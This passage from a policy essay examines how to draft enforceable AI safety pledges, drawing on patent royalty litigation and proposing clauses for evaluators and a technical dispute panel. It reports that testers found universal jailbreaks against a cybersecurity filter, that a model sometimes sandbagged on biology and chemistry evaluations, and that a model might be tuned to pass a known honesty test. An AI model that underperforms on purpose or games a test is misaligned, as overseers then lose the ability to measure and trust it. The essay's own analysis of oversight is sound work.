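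Anyone drafting AI pledges should expect the same reaction, and there are already signs of it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. California can still choose how detailed such frameworks should be, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

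### Scoring the AI pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives some idea of how imprecise AI pledges are. To score the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

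The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company might also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The 17% score is therefore weak evidence of bad security, but it shows that an outsider could not have proved compliance or breach. High scores are limited evidence too, because a company could earn a point for advancing AI safety research while doing little of it. The researchers recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it.

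In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

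A framework that combined the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%. This is useful in negotiations, because a company can hardly call a clause impossible when a competitor has already published it. But no company has adopted all of these practices together, so the figure doesn't show that one company could carry them all out. The researchers also measured documents against an ideal that the companies had never accepted, so a company could score 8% and still keep every promise it had made. They did not check what the companies did in practice, and scoring involved some subjective judgment.

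### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Most safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which require a company to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Stelling and colleagues would add a fallback of pausing development or deployment until the safeguards are good enough. The sample pledge is also an if-then commitment, with the evaluator's confirmation as the condition for going ahead.

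OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its if-then rules in a table. For models with "High" cybersecurity capability, one column lists risks, including the risk that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. The next column lists safeguards, including protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", but does not mention autonomy.

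On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out the required misalignment safeguards. It argued that the High rating alone triggered them, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a weaker predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

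OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when High capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make this meaning explicit. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored the model's use inside the company after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the safeguards report that the framework describes.

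The framework's text offers some support for each side. The entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report when a model is rated High, which makes most sense if autonomy is part of the trigger. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI should make this argument in a safeguards report, where reviewers can test it, rather than use it to skip the report.

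The Midas Project has the better reading of the safeguards column. OpenAI's reading is a reasonable description of the danger, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less chance to sabotage anything. But it makes the trigger depend on an ability OpenAI cannot reliably measure, so an outsider could hardly ever prove that a model had reached the trigger. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

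A similar argument followed the Hugging Face hack in July. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models involved met this criterion on a plain reading. But according to Nolan's article on the hack, he conceded that the phrase left room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models had reached Critical. It first gave a model that rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

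### Which terms are easiest to enforce

The table starts with the terms whose breach is easiest to prove.

| Kind of term | Example | What an enforcer has to show | What the company can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated action | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The date passed and there was no auditor | Whether the firm it hired counts as an auditor |
| Disclosure duty | Publish a risk tier for every new model | The tier is missing | Whether another document will do |
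| If-then rule | Halt development when a model reaches Critical | The model reached the level and work continued | Whether the model reached the level |
| Open standard | Have "adequate" safeguards | The company's judgment was wrong | Almost everything |

OpenAI has also tested a disclosure duty. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the major releases that followed came with tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. Anyone can check for the missing tiers in a few minutes, whereas the argument over autonomy required experts and a close reading of two tables. Even so, a drafter should write "assign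 and publish", because a company that promised only to assign a tier could say it had done so privately.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how hard it is to enforce an open-ended standard. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before the launch, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past a filter that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, methods that defeated the filter on all six sample requests. The British government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a method that worked on 78% of its test requests within 200 attempts each. OpenAI decided that the testers' six methods need not delay the launch, partly because it had other defences, such as monitoring accounts. That decision may have been sensible, but an enforcer who thought it breached the framework would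 have had great difficulty proving it.

The terms whose breach is easiest to prove can also be the least useful, such as a deadline for hiring an auditor. Drafters need to make the most important decision, whether a model is safe enough to release, depend on facts as easy to check as a date or a missing document.

### Redrafting the main clause

A typical vague promise might read: "We will deploy our most capable models only with adequate safeguards, seeking external evaluation as appropriate." It leaves the company to decide which models count, what is adequate and whether anyone else should look. Clause 3 of the sample pledge could instead read:

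> 3. From 1 March 2027, the Company will not Release a Covered Model unless the Evaluator has signed a Confirmation for that model within the previous 60 days.
>
> **Covered Model** means any model, including an updated version of an earlier one, that scores 36% or more on the Body's Biology Test, Version 1, or that the Evaluator has not yet tested on it.
>
> **Required Safeguards** means safeguards that the Evaluator's staff have attacked for 100 hours without finding a method that makes the model answer more than one of the ten Prohibited Requests.
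>
> **Confirmation** means a statement that the Required Safeguards are in place. It must identify the model by a digital fingerprint of its weights and give the date, version and result of each test.
>
> **Release** means letting anyone other than the Company's staff, the Evaluator or a government testing body use the model or copy its weights.

The figures are only illustrations, but the 36% comes from a real test. OpenAI built the test from 52 laboratory protocols into which scientists had introduced errors, and gave it to 12 experts with PhDs. It uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as a warning level. A pledge that said "expert-level knowledge of biology" would be far less clear, because a model can outscore experts on one test and not on another. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex scored above the median expert on a virology test but below the median on a different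 test of laboratory protocols.

Under this draft, an untested model is a Covered Model, so a missing result counts against the company and gives it a reason to arrange the test early. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, the lack of a good test helped OpenAI, because nobody could show that the model was autonomous.

An enforcer would need to prove that people outside the company can use the model and that no valid Confirmation exists for it. The first is usually obvious from the company's own announcement. The second is easy to check because, under clause 6, the Body and the named non-profits receive every Confirmation.

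The drafter should test the 100-hour requirement on existing models before anyone signs. The British institute's result suggests that some current safeguards would fail quickly. If no company could pass, the clause would effectively ban releases, and few would agree to it. It would add little protection if every company passed easily.

### How a precise term can fail

Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The White House pledges support the point. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than those already on the market, and they listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models. That threshold was precise, but today it would cover many small, cheap models. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to refer to each company's own most advanced model,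 which brought back the uncertainty about what "current" meant.

A score can lose its meaning even faster when the test changes. OpenAI keeps adding harder scenarios to its Cyber Range, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. On the set it used in February 2026, the earlier model GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios, or 53%. It failed all four of the new scenarios, and without them it would have scored 8 out of 11, or 73%. A pledge with a 60% threshold would therefore have covered the model without the new scenarios but not with them, which is why the draft names the version of the test.

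Companies can also dispute whether a numerical limit applies to them. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not cover coding models. A later model scored 49%. A score just under the limit may mean that a company made its model more honest, as the rule intended, or only that it trained the model to do well on a known test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The Body should therefore keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly.

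The definition of a model also matters. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had carried out additional ones. The draft clause tries to prevent companies from arguing that earlier evaluations apply to an update by covering updated versions and tying each Confirmation to one set of weights.

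The same model can get different results depending on how it is tested. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about biology or chemistry. The test's rules should therefore state how refusals are scored, how many attempts a model gets and which tools it can use.

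If the pledge uses several tests, the drafter must also specify whether the safeguards apply when a model passes all of them or any one of them. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity only after it had passed the thresholds on three tests, and earlier models had each fallen short on at least one. Under a rule like that, a company can avoid the safeguards by keeping one score low, whereas if passing any one test is enough, it has to keep every score low.

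Even honest employees may find it hard to apply a threshold that could cost their company a release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. It is still a good reason to have the evaluator run the tests, and to let it act when a score looks wrong. The drafter could add:

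> 3A. The Body may replace the Biology Test or change its threshold on 60 days' notice. If the Evaluator has good reason to believe that a model's score understates its abilities, it may treat the model as a Covered Model by giving the Company written reasons before the release.

Companies will probably resist the second sentence, because "good reason" is the kind of open standard the rest of the clause avoids. Without that sentence, though, a score of 35% could allow a company to sell a model that everyone involved believes is dangerous.

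## Deciding what the pledge requires when the parties disagree

The parties can still disagree about the redrafted clauses. A company may put a model's score at 35% while the evaluator puts it at 38%, or the company may deny that the evaluator has "good reason" to distrust a low score. Someone has to settle these disputes, preferably before the release date.

Standards bodies left others to settle the equivalent disputes about royalties. Some forbid members to discuss royalties at meetings, as Contreras notes in *Technical Standards* (2022). Judges therefore had to decide how much a "reasonable" royalty was.

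### How judges put a price on "reasonable"

Judge Robart was the first to work out a reasonable royalty under a FRAND promise, in Microsoft v. Motorola in April 2013. A jury was about to decide whether Motorola had kept its promise, and it needed to know roughly what a reasonable royalty was. Holderman (2013), in *In re Innovatio IP Ventures, LLC Patent Litigation*, describes Robart's method, which adapts one that American patent courts had used for decades. In the older method, the judge imagines the two companies negotiating just before the infringement began, both accepting that the patents are valid and infringed, and works out what royalty they would have agreed on. Robart added that both companies know about the FRAND promise, and that the royalty must leave out any value the invention gained by being in the standard.

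Judges can't observe an imaginary negotiation, but they can estimate how it would have ended from *comparable licences*, which show what companies paid for similar patents. The comparison is rarely straightforward, because one licence may cover thousands of patents for a single lump sum, and another may be cheap because the two companies swapped patents.

The *top-down method* estimates the maximum combined value of all the patents in a standard to one product, then divides it among their owners. It guards against royalty stacking, where many owners each charge a modest royalty and the total exceeds the value of the feature. But it requires a count of the relevant patents and a judgment of how important each one is.

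Motorola had demanded 2.25% of the price of each finished product. Robart relied mainly on comparable rates. For the Wi-Fi patents, he averaged three estimates: 6.114 cents from a patent pool (a group of owners who license their patents together), 3.5 cents from a chip maker's experience, and 0.8 cents from a valuation Motorola had once commissioned. The table compares Motorola's demands with the rates Robart set and the ranges he considered reasonable, both taken from Essential Patent Blog.

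| Motorola's patents | Motorola's demand | Court's rate | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $22.50 on a $1,000 laptop | 0.555 cents | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi | $6 to $8 on an Xbox | 3.471 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |

On the laptop, Motorola's demand was about 4,000 times the court's rate and more than 130 times the top of the video range. The top of that range is almost 30 times the bottom, but this imprecision did not help Motorola because its demand was far above the whole range. A vague promise can be enough to identify a flagrant breach, but it is much less useful in a close case.

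### The calculation in In re Innovatio

Innovatio bought Wi-Fi patents and sued coffee shops, hotels and supermarkets that offered Wi-Fi to customers or used it themselves. Cisco, Netgear and other manufacturers of the equipment joined the case. The parties and Judge James Holderman, in Chicago, agreed to determine the price of a license before deciding whether anyone had infringed. He hoped that knowing the price would help the parties settle.

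Holderman followed Robart's framework, but he was calculating damages and needed a single figure. He found none of the licences that the two sides offered comparable enough, so he adopted a top-down calculation by Gregory Leonard, an economist who gave evidence for the manufacturers:

1. The average price of a Wi-Fi chip was $14.85. The calculation starts from the chip because the chip does what the patents describe, whereas a laptop does a great deal else.
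2. The chip maker's profit was 12.1% of that, or about $1.80. It could not pay more than this in royalties without losing money, so $1.80 is the ceiling for all Wi-Fi patents together.
3. Research on electronics patents suggested that the top tenth of them hold 84% of the total value. That tenth would share about $1.51.
4. About 3,000 patents were essential to Wi-Fi, so the top tenth contained 300. Holderman placed all 19 of Innovatio's patents among them, which gave Innovatio 19/300 of the $1.51.

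In one line:

$14.85 × 0.121 × 0.84 × 19/300 ≈ $0.0956

So Holderman set the royalty for the 19 patents at 9.56 cents per chip.

The precision is a little misleading. If Innovatio's patents had been merely average, each with 1/3,000 of the $1.80, the royalty would have been 1.1 cents. If the ceiling had been the chip's price instead of the profit on it, the royalty would have been 79 cents. Chip prices also fell sharply over the years covered by the average, and a price of $3.50 would have given about 2.3 cents. But the method's great merit is that anyone can see which assumption matters and argue about it.

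The judge's hope of a settlement was partly fulfilled. Cisco settled about four months later, according to RPX's *Cisco's Licensing Agreement Pays NPE Only 3.2 Cents Per Device* (2014). It paid $2.7 million for 85 million devices, about a third of what it would have paid at the court's rate. Cisco had spent $13 million on the litigation.

### From $56 million to $502 million and back to the start

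Innovatio's case was quick compared with Optis v. Apple. Optis, an American patent holder, sued Apple in London in 2019 over patents it says are essential to the 4G mobile standard. English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence, and the dispute came to be about how much Apple should pay for one.

In 2023 the High Court judge, Marcus Smith, rejected every approach the parties and their experts had proposed and devised his own. He pooled figures from several licences and arrived at $5.13 million a year, or $56.43 million over 11 years, plus interest. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal replaced this with 15 cents per device. Wolters Kluwer's *Back to First Principles* puts the resulting lump sum at $502 million for sales from 2013 to 2027, or more than $700 million with interest.

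Most of the ninefold gap came from the choice of comparable licences. The Court of Appeal relied on a licence between Optis and Google instead of the pooled figures. It also held that if several rates are FRAND, the patent holder is entitled to the highest. Its award covered more past sales too, but this made less difference, since four more years at the High Court's annual figure would have added only about $20 million.

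On 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously set aside both awards (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*). It held that the Court of Appeal was wrong in how it relied on the Google licence and wrong about the top of the range. *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal was also wrong to disregard the usual six-year limit on claims for past sales. The High Court must now set the rate again, an outcome Lord Leggatt called "unappealing".

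The Supreme Court was even more critical of the trial judge. Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026) reports that the parties first learned of his method from a draft of his judgment, so their experts had no chance to point out its flaws. The court called this a serious error and wrote that he "had set up the valuation task to fail".

A top-down check would also have raised doubts about the Court of Appeal's figure. If every owner of 4G patents charged in proportion, the total would be about $40 per device, according to Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026). At the hearing, the justices also repeatedly noted that the Court of Appeal had seen only a fraction of the trial evidence.

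The Court of Appeal had decided that the parallel American case should set a floor for the worldwide royalty, according to a UK Supreme Court case summary (2025). But the outcome of the American case was no more stable. ip fray's *Apple's Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a 2020 award of $506 million fell to $300 million at a retrial. An appeals court then threw out the second award, and Apple won the next trial outright.

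After seven years, neither company knows the price of the licence. According to the agreed facts on the UK Supreme Court's website, the trial on the royalty was the last of six, and there will now be another. The licence covers sales only until 2027, so it may well expire before the court finishes setting the price. A patent holder can at least collect interest while it waits, but a ruling in 2033 on whether a company should have released an AI model in 2026 would come too late to be a safeguard.

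### The questions that replace the royalty

Disputes over an AI pledge are likely to be about whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard is adequate. Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disagreed mildly about a threshold in 2026. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the document, where it called it "plausible" that the factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

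METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models assessed was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of a related quantity, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a pledge had depended on whether this number was above two, the choice of method would have decided the case, as it did each time in Optis v. Apple.

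Such questions are harder to settle than a royalty in at least three ways. A judge can find out what Google paid for a patent licence, but there is no market for an acceptable level of risk. The closest comparable is a competitor's safeguard, which may also be inadequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Her objection is strong against a promise to keep that risk "acceptable" but weaker against a promise about the score on a named biology test.

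In a dispute over an AI pledge, the evidence is also secret, and the company holds nearly all of it. Patent licences are confidential too, but each party to a patent dispute has some, and its lawyers can usually read the other side's. Some of the evidence an outsider would need to challenge an AI company could help an attacker get past the safeguards or a competitor catch up.

Tests also change quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user. Companies now also need to test models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An expert who last tested models two years ago may be out of date, and most judges have never tested one.

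The AI question can be much easier in one respect, because the drafter can set a yes-or-no question in advance. Robart had to choose a number between 0.8 and 19.5 cents, whereas under the sample pledge someone has to decide whether a model scored 36% on Version 1 of a test. The company and the body also agree on the test before they know whom it will favour, while litigants choose their valuation methods after they know.

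Even so, the company either may release the model or may not, whereas a court can choose a royalty between two extremes. If the model's score is close to the threshold, a small change in the testing method can determine which. The pledge should therefore state who gets the benefit of the doubt. The Court of Appeal gave it to patent holders by letting them have the top of the royalty range, but the Supreme Court held that they weren't entitled to it.

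### What outside evaluators can and cannot confirm

The evaluator gives the first answer under the sample pledge, and the answer can only be as good as the evaluator's access. Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

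The word "confirm" also needs care. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses "confirmatory assessment" to mean a check of how the company did its tests and whether they support its conclusions, without applying independent methods. The sample pledge goes further by requiring the evaluator's own staff to spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards. The drafter should resist any attempt to replace this with a review of the company's paperwork.

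*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

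Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about its limits. For the sample pledge, level 1 may be enough to show that one set of safeguards withstood 100 hours of attack. Checking that the company hadn't held back its own worst test results would take something closer to level 2. No auditor today can promise to detect a company determined to cheat, so the pledge should cancel any confirmation the company obtained by hiding something.

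Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The closest thing so far to the sample pledge's evaluator is a METR team that began work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving the team access like that of its employees, and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

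Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can redact non-public information from what METR publishes. METR can then disclose the redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

A week after the announcement, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), in Just Security, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The first results gave some reason for this doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that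 could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a respectable reason, and competition lawyers would probably approve of it, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents acting without permission at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

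The arrangement does fairly well on independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and agreed to the access voluntarily, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. It is encouraging that METR still published an unwelcome finding about the early warning threshold. However, the finding did not stop a release, which would have been a harder test of the relationship.

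For a binding pledge, the main weakness is that the company decides what to redact, so in a dispute it would choose which evidence the other side could see. Someone else needs access to the full record and the power to decide which parts must stay secret.

### Choosing who decides

The candidates have quite different strengths.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
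| Court | Days for an urgent temporary order, years for a final judgment | Low, so it depends on each side's experts | High | Hearings are normally public, though judges can protect secrets |
| Arbitration | Usually months | Good if the parties choose specialists | Good, though arbitrators may want repeat business | Private, so the public may never learn the reasons |
| Standing technical panel | Days or weeks, because members already know the tests | High | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Members can see everything and publish an edited decision |
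| Outside evaluator | Immediate | Highest for the model in question | Weak, if it reviews its own finding | Sees a lot, but the company may control what it publishes |

The evaluator should decide first, a standing technical panel should review its decision within weeks, and a court should make the final decision if the dispute continues. Arbitration could replace the court, but a court gives its reasons publicly, which matters a lot when the pledge is meant to protect the public.

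Britain's construction industry offers a precedent for this order. Builders used to wait years for payment while lawyers argued about the quality of their work. Under a 1996 law, either party to a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both must obey the decision at once, but either can still have the dispute decided afresh in court or arbitration. Adjudicators sometimes get it wrong, but most people in the industry prefer a rough decision within a month to waiting five years for a perfect one.

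### The dispute clause

The sample pledge could adopt the same idea:

> 7. (a) Before this Pledge takes effect, the Body will appoint a Technical Panel of three people for three-year terms. No one may serve who has worked for, taken money from or held shares in a signatory or the Evaluator in the previous two years.
>
> (b) The Company, and anyone entitled to enforce clause 3, may refer to the Panel any dispute about a test score, the Required Safeguards or the Evaluator's reasons under clause 3A. A challenge to a Confirmation before Release must reach the Panel within seven days after the Company sends out the Confirmation under clause 6.
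>
> (c) The Panel may see everything the Evaluator saw, ask the Company for more, and have any test run again. It will follow the test rules in force when the Evaluator tested the model, and will hear both sides before departing from those rules. If reasonable readings of the rules give scores on both sides of the threshold, the model is a Covered Model. A Confirmation is void if the Company withheld or misstated anything that could have changed it.
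>
> (d) The Panel will answer each disputed question yes or no, with reasons, within 21 days of the referral. Until it does, the Company will not Release the model. If the Panel misses the deadline, the Evaluator's latest written position applies.
>
> (e) The Panel's answer binds everyone immediately. A court may set it aside. The technical question then returns to the Panel, and the Evaluator's latest written position applies until the Panel answers again. A court makes the final decision on what this Pledge means, but the Panel's reading applies until then.
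>
> (f) The Panel will publish its answer and reasons after the Release, or after six months if there has been none. The Panel alone decides what to redact. It may redact only details that would help someone misuse, steal or copy a model, and it must state whether its answer depended on the redacted details.

Suppose the company puts a model's score at 34% and the evaluator puts it at 38%, because the evaluator let the model try each question ten times. The panel looks up how many attempts the test rules allow. If they allow one, the company is right and clause 3 does not apply, unless the evaluator has given good reasons under clause 3A for distrusting the score. If the rules don't set a number, the score could fall on either side of the 36% threshold, so the model is covered and needs a Confirmation. This resolves doubt in favor of safety and places a moderate burden on the company, which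 can still release the model once its safeguards pass.

Two parts of the clause come directly from Optis v. Apple. The panel must hear both sides before it departs from the agreed test rules, so it cannot surprise them with its own method. A court that finds a mistake does not substitute its own technical answer based on a fraction of the evidence.

Companies are most likely to resist the default in paragraph (d), because it lets a challenger delay a release by sending a letter. But the company must already wait 14 days after sending the Confirmation, and a challenge that arrives on the seventh day leads to a decision by the 28th day, so a baseless challenge delays the release by a further two weeks at most. The opposite default would allow the release while the panel was still deciding, and if the company let outsiders copy the model's weights in that time, no later decision could bring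 them back.

A company whose evaluator has refused to confirm the safeguards, however, can't release the model until it wins its case before the panel or improves the safeguards. Even if the panel is slow, the company still has to wait, so it has no reason to slow the panel down by withholding documents.

The scheme could still fail for lack of suitable people. Many people who know how to attack a model's safeguards work for AI companies or for evaluators, and paragraph (a) rules them out for two years. Universities and government testing institutes could supply some members. If the body cannot find three eligible people, shortening the two years would be better than letting companies nominate their own staff. All signatories should fund the panel through a levy, so that no member's fee depends on the company whose case the panel is deciding.

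Clause 5, which lists what the named organisations can sue over, should now include clause 7. Otherwise they could sue over a forbidden release but would have no clear right to make the company cooperate with the panel.

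## Choosing the law and the court

Clause 7 gives a court the final say on what the pledge means, but it doesn't identify the court. ETSI's undertaking doesn't identify one either, though it specifies French law. Because there is also no international court for patent licences, companies have taken disputes about worldwide licences to whichever national court they expected to favour them.

### How national courts came to decide worldwide licences

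A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, but companies usually license their patents worldwide in a single agreement. A judge deciding what an implementer is entitled to under one country's patents may therefore end up considering patents everywhere.

This first caused a serious conflict in Microsoft v. Motorola. While Judge Robart was considering the FRAND promise in Seattle, Motorola asked the court in Mannheim to ban sales of the Xbox and Windows in Germany. In April 2012 Robart ordered Motorola not to enforce any German ban until he had ruled. The Mannheim court granted the ban in May, and in September the Ninth Circuit upheld Robart's order. His order was a form of anti-suit injunction, which forbids a party from pursuing a case in another country's courts or enforcing a judgment it wins there. Robart had no authority over the German judges, but Motorola was an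 American company and he could punish it for disobeying him.

In August 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled in Unwired Planet v. Huawei that English courts could set the terms of a worldwide licence, even if one side objected. Huawei argued that foreign courts should deal with foreign patents. The court answered that English judges were interpreting a promise made in an industry where worldwide licences are normal, not deciding whether the foreign patents were valid. Huawei could take the worldwide licence or stop selling infringing phones in Britain.

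The British market can be a tiny part of the dispute. Arnold (2026) points out in *Acer Incorporated & Anor v Nokia Technologies Oy* that Britain made up less than 0.5% of the relevant market in a later case between Nokia and Oppo.

Since July 2026, it has also been clear that an implementer can start the case. Tesla, which wanted to sell 5G cars in Britain, challenged the price of a joint licence to about 170,000 patents. The defendants, InterDigital and the licensing agent Avanci, were based outside Britain. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc* (2026), the claim could go ahead because it principally concerned InterDigital's British patents, even if the resulting licence would be worldwide. The court accepted that companies would shop around for a favourable forum, and called this "an inherent consequence of the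 ETSI regime".

### China and the World Trade Organization

Also in August 2020, China's Supreme People's Court approved anti-suit injunctions in patent cases, with a fine of 1 million yuan (then about $145,000) a day for violations, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). A court in Wuhan soon used one to protect the phone maker Xiaomi from InterDigital's lawsuits abroad. Courts in Delhi and Munich responded with anti-anti-suit injunctions, which forbid a party to seek or enforce an anti-suit injunction.

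The European Union took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO), losing on the main point at first but winning on appeal in July 2025. The arbitrators held that WTO members must "not frustrate the patent owner's ability to exercise the exclusive rights" that another member has granted, as quoted in China IPR's *The WTO’s Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025).

China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy in a notice of 23 September 2025. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports no known Chinese anti-suit injunctions in such cases since the award. But its author could not find the notice on the court's website in April 2026, and Chinese courts had not publicly repudiated the underlying doctrine.

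Chinese courts also set worldwide royalties, as a court in Chongqing did in 2023 for Oppo over Nokia's objections. The EU has challenged this practice in a second WTO case, which was still pending in October 2026, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026).

The EU complains that Chinese courts set these terms "without the consent of both parties". Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* asks why an irrevocable promise to license is not already consent. A patent holder that promises fair terms to everyone should expect someone to ask a court what those terms are. But promising fair terms does not mean consenting to a particular court, and the drafter of an AI pledge can avoid this argument by including both the duty and consent to a named court in the text.

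### Interim licences and the European response

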